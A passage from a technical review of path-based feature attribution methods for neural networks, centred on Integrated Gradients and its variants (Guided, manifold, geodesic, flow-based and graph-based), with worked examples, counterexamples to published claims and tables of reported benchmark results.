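The claim about path methods relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that the theorem assumes costs never fall as demand rises and shares are never negative. Neither assumption carries over to networks, because a network's output can fall as a feature increases. Without these assumptions, the axioms allow paths that double back, such as the lap around the square, which gives x₁ a score of −1 even though raising x₁ never lowers x₁x₂ there. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths by adding an axiom that no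 score may be negative if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods that use *monotone* paths, along which no feature doubles back.

Symmetry restricts a path only if two features equal each other at both the baseline and the input. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight in that case and curved otherwise, so it satisfies the axiom without being Integrated Gradients. They call the construction artificial and see no reason to use it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule it out by also requiring that scores not depend on the features' units or zero points. If every feature differs between the baseline and the input, shifting and rescaling the features can turn the baseline into (0, …, 0) and the input into (1,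 …, 1) without changing any score, so every path must be a stretched copy of one basic path. Symmetry requires the coordinates of that basic path to stay equal, so it must be the diagonal.

This uniqueness result covers single monotone paths, so it does not exclude Shapley values, which average many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn single out Integrated Gradients from a wider class of methods, but only by using less familiar axioms. One set includes *proportionality*: if the output depends only on the sum of the features, the scores from a zero baseline must be proportional to the features' values. This makes sense for investors who pay into a common fund, but less obviously for pixels. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one attribution method is best, and Sarpong and Commey treat the path and the baseline as modelling choices that a study should report.

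### Baselines, saturation and numerical error

None of these axioms selects a baseline. For f = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1), f is 0 at the baselines (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Starting from (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2). Starting from (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), because x₁ does not change. Starting from (0, 1), it gives (1, 0).

A feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Black pixels therefore get no credit under the common choice of a black baseline, even in a picture of a blackbird. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a near-zero output and no visible signal. They warned that a near-zero output alone is not enough, because an adversarial example can also have one and would leave artefacts in the attribution. Later methods average over several baselines, such as a black and a white image or a sample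 of training images. The attributions then add up to f(x) minus the average output at the baselines.

*Saturation* causes a different problem. Let

f = min(10x₁, 1) + 3(x₂ − x₃),

with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1). Along the straight path, x₂ and x₃ stay equal and cancel, so the output rises from 0 to 1 over the first tenth of the path and then stays at 1.

| Part of the path | Change in output | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
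|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Remaining nine tenths | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | −2.7 |
| Whole path | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |

The features x₂ and x₃ get most of their scores from parts of the path where the output does not change. Whether that is a fault depends on which input changes the attribution is meant to explain. If x₂ alone fell to zero, the output would fall by 3. But if x₂ and x₃ are neighbouring pixels that always have the same brightness in realistic images, no realistic change would reveal the separate effect of either pixel.

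*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in an image network. After the first third of the path, the output hardly changed, but the gradient stayed large and pointed almost at right angles to the path. Because these gradients were correlated from step to step, they did not cancel over the path as unrelated gradients might, and scores built up on irrelevant pixels.

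Saturation also makes the integral harder to compute. Software approximates it with a sum over B equally spaced points. In the example, five points all land on the plateau, so x₁ gets a score of 0 instead of 1. Fifteen points give 0.67, and 255 give 0.98. For a smooth network, the error in each score is at most M‖x − x′‖²/(2B), where M is the Hessian's largest stretching factor on the path. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) use a similar bound to argue for short paths with little curvature. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the right total. This check would catch the error in the example, but not errors that cancel between features.

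If a function has sharp bends, a small change in the input can cause a large change in even the exact scores. With f = min(x₁, x₂) and a baseline of (0, 0), the input (1, 1.01) gets the scores (1, 0), while (1, 0.99) gets (0, 0.99), because the two straight paths lie on opposite sides of the line x₁ = x₂, where the function bends. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps cannot occur if the gradient changes at a limited rate.

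### Steering around large gradients

Some methods that address these faults depart far from the original scheme. Manifold Integrated Gradients follows a learned data manifold, *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses the model's class probabilities to guide the path, and *IG2* starts from a counterfactual. Guided Integrated Gradients (Kapishnikov et al.) keeps the usual baseline and changes only the order in which features move.

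Guided Integrated Gradients looks for a path that makes the sum of the absolute values of the contributions as small as possible. Finding the best such path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so the method chooses the path step by step. Each step moves only the 10 per cent of features with the smallest absolute derivatives, among those that have not yet reached their final values. Most pixels therefore reach their final values while the network barely responds to them.

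Green's theorem implies that changing the path can redistribute only the credit that comes from interactions between features. Guided Integrated Gradients therefore leaves the scores of 3 and −3 in the saturation example unchanged. When features do interact, choosing which feature to move at each step can make the scores unstable. For f = x₁x₂ + 0.01x₂, the derivatives at (0, 0) are 0 and 0.01, so x₁, which has the smaller derivative, moves first, and the scores at (1, 1) are (0, 1.01). If the small term is 0.01x₁ instead, the scores are (1.01, 0). The straight path gives (0.5, 0.51) for the first function and (0.51, 0.5) for the second.

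An anchored version divides the straight line into equal segments and applies the rule within each one, so the path returns to the line at the end of each segment. With 20 anchors, the attributions for x₁x₂ + 0.01x₂ are about (0.48, 0.53). Kapishnikov and colleagues compared both versions with human annotations of the relevant image regions. In this comparison, a score of 1 means that the map ranks every relevant pixel above every other pixel, and 0.5 is chance.

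| Method | ImageNet photographs (Inception network) | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, which ignores the network | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| GradCAM | 0.761 | 0.837 |

Without anchors, the method did worse on retina scans than the edge detector. The anchored version did better than Integrated Gradients on both datasets. It also did better in a test that uses no human annotations. This test reveals the highest-ranked regions first and measures how quickly the network's confidence recovers. For the same ImageNet network, the score rose from 0.499 to 0.546.

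Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They integrated along 10,000 closed loops, each from an image through random points and back, and counted any nonzero score as an error, because a loop and its reverse cancel. Guided Integrated Gradients had 19 to 28 per cent of the squared error of Integrated Gradients. But by Green's theorem, a loop of straight lines has nonzero scores whenever features interact inside it, so the test partly measures feature interactions in the network rather than errors in the method.

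### Learning the baseline

Choi and colleagues argue that every fixed baseline introduces its own bias. A black baseline hides dark features, a blurred one works poorly on blurred images, and a noisy one gives erratic scores on noisy images. Their method, UNI, computes a baseline for each image. It first takes one training step that raises the loss on the image instead of lowering it, which produces a copy of the network that has partly "unlearned" the image. It then searches for a small change to the image that makes the original network respond as the copy does to the unchanged image. The changed image is the baseline, and the attribution path is a straight line from it to the original image.

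On ResNet-18, the network's confidence rose almost steadily along UNI's paths. The rank correlation between confidence and position on the path was 0.97 for UNI and 0.69 for Integrated Gradients. When Choi and colleagues inserted pixels in order of importance, the area under the confidence curve was 0.64 for UNI and 0.26 for Integrated Gradients. The rank correlation between the maps before and after an attack on the explanation was 0.27 for UNI and 0.09 for Integrated Gradients, so UNI was more robust but still far from stable.

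The baseline may be too close to the image to represent missing features. By default, the change from image to baseline has a length of 0.25. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over 150,528 features, each feature moves by about a sixth of one level on a 255-level scale, which is too small to see. If such a change lowers the network's confidence, the baseline resembles an adversarial example, which Sundararajan and colleagues warned against using. Since each score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the map also partly shows the change itself.

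### Reweighting each step

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight path and the black baseline but divide the output differently. If the output changes by δf in one step, feature i receives wᵢδf, where

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

and gᵢ is the partial derivative. These are the most even weights that still give a required amount of emphasis to sensitive features. A low temperature τ concentrates the credit on the features with the largest derivatives, and a high one spreads it evenly. The weights sum to one, so completeness still holds.

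In the saturation example, with the recommended τ = 3, x₁ receives almost all the weight on the first tenth of the path. After that the output doesn't change, so there is nothing more to attribute, and the scores are almost exactly (1, 0, 0). This removes the contributions from the plateau, but the scores no longer reflect that changing x₂ alone would change the output by 3.

The method also violates the dummy axiom, because no weight is ever zero. For f = x₁, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), x₁ scores 0.58 and x₂ scores 0.42, even though f does not depend on x₂. Multiplying the output by ten changes the scores to almost exactly 10 and 0, so how credit is divided depends on the scale of the output.

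Myana and colleagues prove that, if the gradient is continuous, the part of the attribution's change that comes from the weights when the input changes slightly has a limit proportional to 1/τ. They tested their method on eleven image networks and measured fidelity by adding and removing pixels. On average, its fidelity was within half a per cent of the best competitor's. Its maps matched annotated objects about 24 per cent better than the next-best method's and were about 47 times more stable.

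Part of the gain in stability follows from the design, because a high temperature pushes every map towards the same uniform grey, which is stable but uninformative. Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3 because higher values made it harder to tell informative features from uninformative ones. The gain also depends on the measure. For ResNet-101, the largest change in the map was about 8,000 times smaller than with Integrated Gradients, but only about 28 times smaller on a measure that accounts for the map's overall size.

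### Reporting the interaction

One can report an interaction directly instead of choosing how to divide the credit for it. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) gives each feature four scores that describe its role across a dataset rather than in a single prediction. The last column of the table lists the scores of x₁ for f = x₁x₂, with inputs spread evenly over the unit square.

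| Score | Definition | Value for x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Average absolute value of ∂f/∂xᵢ | 1/2 |
| Volatility | Variance of ∂f/∂xᵢ | 1/12 |
| Non-linearity | Average absolute value of ∂²f/∂xᵢ² | 0 |
| Interaction | Average absolute value of ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, summed over the other features j | 1 |

The interaction score uses the same mixed derivative as Green's theorem. If a feature has no interaction anywhere in a region, every path through that region gives it the same attribution.

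On a dataset of Californian house prices, the impact scores correlated at 0.96 with average absolute Shapley values, so the other three scores provide the new information. Najafi and colleagues tested these three on artificial loan data in which they had made two features interact. A network that explained 99 per cent of the variation in the target had high interaction scores for exactly that pair. The scores stayed low for the first 60 passes through the training data, then rose sharply along with the network's accuracy. A smaller network that explained only 25 per cent of the variation did not show the intended pattern.

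These scores describe a slightly different function from the original network, because Najafi and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus during the analysis, as in β-smoothing. The computation required also grows with the square of the number of features. A standard ImageNet photograph has about 11 billion pairs of features, so the full interaction score is practical mainly for tables with few columns.

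## Does routing the path through realistic inputs improve attributions?

The straight path of Integrated Gradients mixes the baseline and the input pixel by pixel. The image halfway between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog looks like a double exposure. With a black baseline, the halfway image is the original photograph at half brightness. The training data contain few such images, so training does little to constrain the classifier's gradients there, yet the integral gives those gradients the same weight as gradients at realistic images.

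For example, suppose realistic inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, and both paths run from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The midpoint of the straight path is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.29 inside the circle. For f = x₁x₂, the straight path gives the scores (−0.5, 0.5), while the arc of the circle gives (−0.79, 0.79). By Green's theorem, the difference comes from the interaction between the features in the region between the two paths, where there are no realistic inputs. Changing the model only near the middle of the straight path could change that path's scores but not the arc's.

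Unrealistic images are only one suspected cause of noisy attribution maps. Kapishnikov and colleagues list three others: curvature, errors in approximating the integral, and the choice of baseline.

### Following a learned manifold

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* replaces the straight line with a path through images that a generative model can produce. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder with decoder g on the images. In the experiments, it compresses an image of 110,592 numbers to 9,216 latent coordinates.
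2. Measure latent distances with the pullback metric JᵀJ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. The length of a latent path then equals the length of the path of decoded images in pixel space.
3. Find a geodesic between the latent points of the baseline and the input. Start with evenly spaced points z₀, …, z_T on a straight latent line, keep the two ends fixed, and move the other points by gradient descent to reduce the sum of ‖g(zᵢ₊₁) − g(zᵢ)‖².
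4. Apply the usual path formula to the decoded images, which gives one score per pixel value.

When the third step has converged, every intermediate point satisfies

Jᵀ(g(zᵢ₊₁) − 2g(zᵢ) + g(zᵢ₋₁)) = 0.

The bracket is twice the vector from the current image to the midpoint of its two neighbours. The equation requires this vector to be perpendicular to every direction in which the decoder can move the image. On the circle, evenly spaced points satisfy the condition because the vector points towards the centre.

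An autoencoder trained only on photographs reproduces a black image badly, so the training data also included black and white images. This lets the path start at the usual black baseline, but that baseline is still unrealistic. The path may also have to cross other unrealistic images, because a continuous decoder turns a continuous latent path into a continuous path of images. If Brown and colleagues are right that different classes lie on disconnected surfaces, any such path between two classes must leave the data manifold somewhere.

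The experiments used photographs of 37 pet breeds and 102 kinds of flower. The classifiers started from three pretrained image networks and were then trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions, paired with the original labels.

| Measure | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies | Manifold Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the map under small perturbations, pets | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
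| The same, flowers | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Infidelity, pets | 7.65 | 4.30 | 1.86 |
| Infidelity, flowers | 15.26 | 9.81 | 3.46 |
| Similarity of maps before and after an attack, pets | 0.36–0.48 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.86–0.91 |
| The same, flowers | 0.35–0.41 | 0.52–0.63 | 0.71–0.86 |

*Infidelity* is the average squared error when the attribution map predicts how the output responds to large perturbations, so lower is better.

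The attack results are weaker evidence than they look. The attacker altered each image to change its ordinary Integrated Gradients map, not its map along the geodesic, and *Manifold Integrated Gradients* acknowledges that new attacks could target the method itself. The autoencoder also removes part of the perturbation when it reconstructs the image, whichever latent path the method follows. Comparing the geodesic with a straight line in latent space would separate the two effects, but the paper shows straight-line maps only for sample images, and one of them closely resembles the geodesic map. The numbers in the table therefore don't show how much the geodesic adds to the autoencoder's effect.

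Training on reconstructions also limits what the method can explain. A hospital that already uses a classifier would have to replace it with one trained on reconstructions, or explain how the existing classifier responds to reconstructions, which were not in its training data.

### Realistic paths and normal gradients

Even when a path stays on the data manifold, the model's values there don't determine the individual scores. If the realistic inputs are the points on the line x₂ = 2x₁, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) passes only through realistic inputs. The model fₖ = x₁ + k(2x₁ − x₂) has gradient (1 + 2k, −k), so its scores along this path are (1 + 2k, −2k). The models with k = 0 and k = 1,000 agree on every realistic input, but their scores are (1, 0) and (2001, −2000). The part of the gradient perpendicular to the line adds 0.8 + 2k to the score for x₁ and subtracts the same amount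 from the score for x₂, so it doesn't change their sum.

Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, make a similar objection: a geodesic neither settles the choice of baseline nor ensures that the attribution is tangent to the manifold. They keep the straight path and choose the baseline instead. Their goal, a tangent attribution, comes from *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. They estimate the tangent directions at the input from an autoencoder, then use gradient descent to find a baseline x′ that minimises

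E(x′) = ½‖P⊥ IG(x, x′)‖²,

where P⊥ is the projection onto the normal directions.

Simpson and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, clothing images, CIFAR-10 and pictures of facial expressions. In three example images, the tangent share of the attribution's squared length was 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 0.06 to 0.24 for a zero baseline. The search directly reduces the normal part, so a high tangent share shows that the optimisation worked but not that the map describes the classifier better. They did not test whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction.

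They also report that standard baselines on CIFAR-10 fall well below the level expected of a random vector, but they compare a squared share with an unsquared one. With 144 tangent directions and 3,072 features, the chance level for the squared share is 144/3,072, or about 0.05. They draw their reference line at the square root of that value, 0.22.

Minimising E can also shrink the whole attribution without turning it towards the tangent space. For f = x₁ at the input (1, 2), Integrated Gradients gives (1 − x₁′, 0), which is 20 per cent tangent for every baseline with x₁′ ≠ 1. Since E = 0.4(1 − x₁′)², gradient descent moves x₁′ towards 1, where the attribution is zero.

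### Scoring directions instead of pixels

In *Riemannian Integrated Gradients*, Costanza and Simpson (2025) assign scores to tangent directions. They carry a tangent direction u from the input to the baseline along a geodesic by *parallel transport*, which keeps the direction from turning relative to the surface. At each point, they multiply the model's slope along the transported direction by the component of the path's velocity in that direction, then integrate this product along the path to get the score of u.

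This formula uses only slopes along the manifold, so two models that agree on the manifold get the same scores. The data line has a single tangent direction, and its score is 1 for every k. The scores for any set of perpendicular unit directions that spans the tangent space add up to the difference in output, so completeness still holds.

The individual scores depend on which directions the user chooses. For f = x₁x₂ on the flat plane, with the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two axes score 1/2 each, but the two diagonal directions score 1 and 0. Costanza and Simpson propose a natural choice, the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix built from the integral. The scores are then the matrix's eigenvalues. In flat space with a straight path, at most two eigenvalues are nonzero, so an image would get at most two nonzero scores. Each would be for a pattern spread over many pixels, which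 is much harder to read than an attribution map. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work.

### Paths through a graph

Two points on a manifold can have more than one shortest path between them. On a sphere, for instance, infinitely many connect the two poles. Two nodes in a graph can also have several shortest paths between them, and *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2025) uses all of them. In a citation network, each node is an article, which a graph neural network classifies from its own features and those of its neighbours. A straight line between the features of two articles passes through combinations of features that no article has.

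The graph-based method instead moves from node to node along the edges, so it needs no generative model. At each step it multiplies the change in each feature by the partial derivative at the current node. The baseline is one of the nodes farthest from the node being explained, and the method adds up the results over all shortest paths between the two. There can be many such paths, with 184,756 between opposite corners of an 11 × 11 grid.

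The large steps break completeness. For f = x², a single step from 0 to 1 gives a score of 0 because the derivative at 0 is zero, but the output rises by 1. The published proof avoids this by treating each path as continuous. Even then, the scores add up to the difference in output multiplied by the number of paths.

On four artificial datasets with a known correct explanation, the overlap between the nodes highlighted by the graph-based method and the correct ones was 0.10 to 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match. Ordinary Integrated Gradients reached at most 0.06 with any of three baselines. On three citation networks, erasing the features of the nodes highlighted by the graph-based method lowered the predicted probability by 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 for the best ordinary baseline. Part of the difference may come from erasing more nodes, since on the Pubmed network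 the graph-based method highlighted 22 per cent of the nodes and the best ordinary baseline 7 per cent.

### Following a generative flow

In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a generative model to choose both the baseline and the path. Their model, a *Rectified Flow*, learns a velocity for every point and time, so that random noise moving with this velocity turns into an image. To explain an image, they run the flow backwards to find the noise that would have produced it. That noise is the baseline, and the path is the flow's trajectory from the noise to the image.

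Many flows turn the same noise distribution into the same image distribution. Zhang and colleagues treat the flow with the lowest average squared speed as the ideal, which solves the *optimal transport* problem. This flow pairs noise points with images to minimize the average squared distance between them, then moves each noise point to its image in a straight line at constant speed.

A short path need not belong to the optimal transport solution, because optimal transport also determines which points to connect. Suppose the starting points are 0 and 1 and the destinations are 2 and 3. Moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 gives a total squared distance of 2² + 2² = 8, while moving 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 gives 3² + 1² = 10. All four paths are straight, but only the first pairing is optimal. A further round of training, *Reflow*, straightens the learned trajectories but doesn't guarantee the best pairing. In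 a ten-dimensional test with a known solution, it reduced the excess over the optimum from 22 to 0.2 per cent.

With exact optimal transport, the method is Integrated Gradients with a baseline matched to the input. Its path then blends noise with the image, so it does not stay on the data manifold, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it does. In their main image experiments, the learned trajectories were only 1 to 2 per cent longer than straight lines. They also compared the trajectory with a straight line between the same endpoints on a subset of CIFAR-10.

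| Baseline and path | Deletion, black pixels (lower is better) | Deletion, blurred pixels (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual baseline, straight line | 0.183 | 0.387 | 0.418 |
| Flow's baseline, straight line | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.429 |
| Flow's baseline, flow's trajectory | 0.180 | 0.313 | 0.430 |

The deletion scores measure how much of the classifier's response remains as the top-ranked pixels are removed, and the insertion score measures how well the response recovers as they are restored. Changing the baseline improved all three scores, while following the trajectory made both deletion scores slightly worse and barely changed the insertion score. The flow method's advantage over Integrated Gradients also varies between datasets. When top-ranked pixels were replaced with black, its deletion score on CIFAR-10 was 0.46, against 0.67 for Integrated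 Gradients, but on photographs of faces the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.184 and 0.188.

### Errors in the generative model

The methods depend on learned models to different degrees.

| Method | What must be accurate | Main work for each explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | The decoder, all along the path | Up to 300 rounds of adjusting the path |
| Tangentially aligned Integrated Gradients | The tangent directions at the input | Recomputing Integrated Gradients at each step of the baseline search |
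| Riemannian Integrated Gradients | The manifold and its metric | A geodesic and parallel transport |
| Graph-based Integrated Gradients | No generative model | All shortest paths to the baseline node |
| Generative transport | The flow, along the trajectory | Running the flow backwards and forwards, plus 50 gradients by default |

An error in the generative model can change an attribution even if the classifier stays the same. If an autoencoder blurs away a cat's whiskers, they never appear on the path and get no credit, even if the deployed classifier relies on them. Zhang and colleagues warn that a generator trained on data with misleading correlations can pass its own biases into the attribution. They measured how much the result depends on the generator by training three flows with different random seeds. The rank correlation between the resulting attributions was only 0.66 after one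 round of training. Reflow raised it to 0.88, but the main image experiments used flows trained for only one round.

They answer this problem with an error bound. If the learned velocity differs from the ideal by at most ε, each attribution score differs by at most Cε. The constant C grows with e^L, where L limits how fast the velocity varies from point to point. At L = 5, e^L is about 148. The proof also assumes that the classifier's gradient has no jumps, which rules out ReLU networks. Nobody knows ε for real images, so they compared earlier versions of a flow with its final version instead. The correlation between velocity error and attribution error was typically above 0.95, but the final version may be far from the ideal.

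Manifold Integrated Gradients avoids part of the problem by training the classifier on the generator's output. A classifier trained on images without sharp whiskers is unlikely to rely on them, so their absence from the path matters less. But the original classifier may still rely on them, and the attribution would not show this. The flow method keeps the original classifier and ends its path at the exact input, so a user can repeat the explanation with a second, independently trained flow and check which scores change.

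## Does measuring distance by the model's own response improve attributions?

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) measures distance using the classifier itself, whereas *Manifold Integrated Gradients* uses a generative model. Its method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, measures a small step by how much it changes the classifier's output, then looks for a short path from the baseline to the input. The method needs no generative model and explains the classifier as it is. Salek and Enguehard argue that keeping a path close to realistic data can obscure a model's biases, while choosing the path by the model's own response can make them more visible.

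### Crossing a steep boundary at an angle

Their first example is the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. A small ReLU network that separates the crescents is almost flat inside each one and very steep at the boundary. Points well inside the same crescent get nearly the same output, so their attribution scores, computed from a common baseline, have nearly the same sum. Yet Integrated Gradients splits that sum between the two features very differently from point to point, and sometimes gives one feature a large positive score and the other a large negative one.

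The angle at which the path crosses the boundary can explain this. Suppose the output rises by 1 across a thin, straight band with unit normal n, and the path crosses the band in the direction v. The gradient inside the band is a multiple of n, so feature i contributes in proportion to nᵢvᵢ. The contributions must add up to 1, which gives

Aᵢ = nᵢvᵢ / (n · v).

For n = (0.6, 0.8), the scores are as follows.

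| Direction of the path | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), straight across | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1), at a glancing angle | −3 | 4 |

If every path bent to cross the band straight on, all points on the far side would get the same scores.

### A metric of rank one

For a single output f, the Jacobian has one row, the gradient, so the pullback metric is G = ∇f∇fᵀ. A small step v has squared length (∇f · v)². Every column of G is a multiple of ∇f, so G has rank one. With 150,528 input features, steps in 150,527 independent directions have length zero.

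*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022) studies such degenerate metrics on neural networks and uses them to group inputs into equivalence classes. A later part of the series, *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024), uses the term *null curve* for a path that moves through the input space but has length zero. Here, the null curves are the paths along level sets.

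By the chain rule, the length of a whole path is

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |∇f · γ′(t)| dt = ∫₀¹ |d/dt f(γ(t))| dt,

which is the total amount by which the output rises and falls. This can't be less than |f(x) − f(x′)|, and every path along which the output never reverses reaches that minimum. For f = x₁x₂, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the two paths along the edges of the square all have length 1. Their scores are (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the metric does not determine the attribution. Two of these shortest paths also treat the features unequally, although Salek and Enguehard argue that their method preserves symmetry.

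They acknowledge the rank-one problem but say that it leaves geodesics undetermined in flat regions. The problem extends well beyond those regions: the gradient of x₁x₂ is zero only at the origin, yet its geodesics are undetermined elsewhere too. They also infer from the length formula that geodesics avoid steep regions. But a path along which the output rises by 1 has length 1 whether the slope is steep or gentle, and a path through a steep region at constant output has length zero.

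### Adding a small Euclidean term

One remedy that Salek and Enguehard discuss is to use G = ∇f∇fᵀ + εI, which adds ε‖v‖² to the squared length of each step, so every step has a positive length. With ε = 1, this is the distance a hiker covers on a landscape whose height is f. For other values of ε, it is √ε times the distance the hiker would cover if the height were f/√ε. A very large ε makes the landscape almost flat, and the method approaches ordinary Integrated Gradients.

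A small ε breaks the ties. With ε = 0.01, the straight path for x₁x₂ has length 1.02 and the two edge paths have length 1.10. The straight path is the only shortest path for every positive ε, because this landscape is saddle-shaped everywhere and has only one shortest path between any two points. On other landscapes, the shortest path may bend around a hill instead of going over it.

However small ε is, only the Euclidean term distinguishes between paths that would be tied without it. This brings back the dependence on units, because changing a feature's unit changes ‖v‖ but not ∇f · v.

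### Two ways to search for the path

For simple data, Salek and Enguehard connect each sampled point to its nearest neighbours and use a standard algorithm to find the shortest route through the resulting graph. They define the length of each connection as its Euclidean length times the average magnitude of the gradient along it. Unlike their metric, this length ignores the angle between the gradient and the step, which suits their aim better. In the band example, crossing straight on has length 1 and crossing at the glancing angle has length 7.07, while both have length 1 under the rank-one metric ∇f∇fᵀ. The graph search therefore favours straight crossings.

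The printed formula for the graph version has a separate error. It multiplies the average gradient on each segment by the whole displacement from baseline to input instead of the displacement along that segment. For f(x) = x and a path from 0 to 1 in ten segments, it would give a score of 10. The formula in the paper's theorem is the usual path integral, which gives 1.

A graph would need far too many points for images, so the second search starts with a straight path and moves its points to reduce an energy. With γᵢ⁰ for the original position of the point γᵢ, the printed energy is

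E = Σᵢ (‖γᵢ − γᵢ⁰‖ − β‖∇f(γᵢ)‖).

The first term keeps the path near the straight line. The second should penalise steep regions, but the minus sign means that minimising E favours them. According to the accompanying text, a larger β makes the path avoid large gradients more strongly, so the sign may be a misprint. The search uses *variational inference*, which fits a normal distribution to each point's displacement so that low-energy paths become likely. Salek and Enguehard describe the results as heuristic approximations to geodesics.

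### The No-Cancellation theorem

Salek and Enguehard also propose a new axiom, which the 2026 revision of their paper calls *No-Cancellation Completeness*:

|A₁| + … + |A_d| = |f(x) − f(x′)|.

Their theorem is that a path satisfies this equation if and only if it is the geodesic under ∇f∇fᵀ. They assume that f has a continuous gradient, that the gradient is nonzero along the path except perhaps at isolated points, and that a geodesic exists.

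A simple counterexample, not in the paper, contradicts the theorem. Let f = x₁ − x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1). The gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so every path gives the scores (2, −1). Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by only 1, so no path satisfies the axiom. Yet all the theorem's assumptions hold, and a shortest path exists. The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the straight path, so that path has length 1, the smallest possible under the paper's definition.

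The error in the proof is the claim that a geodesic always moves parallel to the gradient. If it did, then γ′ = λ∇f and each feature would contribute λ(∂f/∂xᵢ)² at every moment, so contributions of opposite sign could not occur while the output was rising. But a shortest path need not follow the gradient. In the example, the straight path moves in the direction (2, 1), while a path that follows the gradient from (0, 0) stays on the line x₂ = −x₁ and never reaches the input.

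The other half of the theorem also fails, because a path's scores can satisfy the axiom even when the path is not the shortest. For f = x₁ + x₂, a path from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and back to (1, 1) gives the scores (1, 1), which satisfy the axiom. Measured by the total change in f along the path, its length is 6, while the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has length 2.

It is also doubtful that attributions should satisfy the axiom. In the loan example from the beginning, with a baseline of zero income and zero debt, income contributes 3 and debt contributes −2. The applicant's income raised the score and their debt lowered it, and an attribution without cancellation could not show both effects.

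### How well Geodesic Integrated Gradients performed

On the half-moons data, Salek and Enguehard ranked points by |A₁| + |A₂| and calculated the share of the top half that the network assigned to the class far from the baseline. Averaged over noise levels, this share was 0.89 for the graph search, 0.84 for the variational search and 0.81 for Integrated Gradients. Occlusion, which hides features and records the change in output, reached 0.87. The test penalises cancellation but doesn't check how a method divides credit between the features, so a method that always gave the whole change in output to x₁ would do well.

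They used the variational search with a black baseline to explain predictions for 100 randomly chosen photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset. *Comprehensiveness* is the average fall in the predicted class's probability when the highest-ranked features are masked. The log-odds score measures the effect of the same masking on a logarithmic scale. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Log-odds score | Seconds per image |
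|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.16 | 0.86 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 1.28 | under 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 1.25 | about 1 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.20 | 1.18 | about 5 |
| Geodesic Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 1.44 | about 840 |

The gain over a random ranking roughly doubled, from 0.05 to 0.11, but the method took 840 times as much computation as Integrated Gradients. Salek and Enguehard give no confidence intervals, citing limited computing power, and argue that the differences are large enough to be meaningful with 100 images. Whether they are depends on how much the scores vary between images, which the paper doesn't report. Salek and Enguehard could have estimated an interval by resampling the 100 existing results, without generating any new explanations.

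A bent path also helps when the baseline is black, because a black pixel can become brighter along the path and then return to black, which allows it a nonzero score. In one example, Integrated Gradients gives almost no credit to black jet aircraft, but the geodesic method does give them credit.

### Planning the path between predictions

Martino and Tschiatschek measure the response of all the class probabilities together. Their method, FRInGe, starts at the input and moves towards an image for which the classifier would give all C classes the same probability, 1/C. This uniform prediction is the most uncertain one possible (it has maximum entropy). FRInGe does not need a baseline image.

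FRInGe first plans a path between the two predictions using the *Fisher–Rao metric*. A small change dp in the probabilities has squared length

Σ (dp_c)² / p_c,

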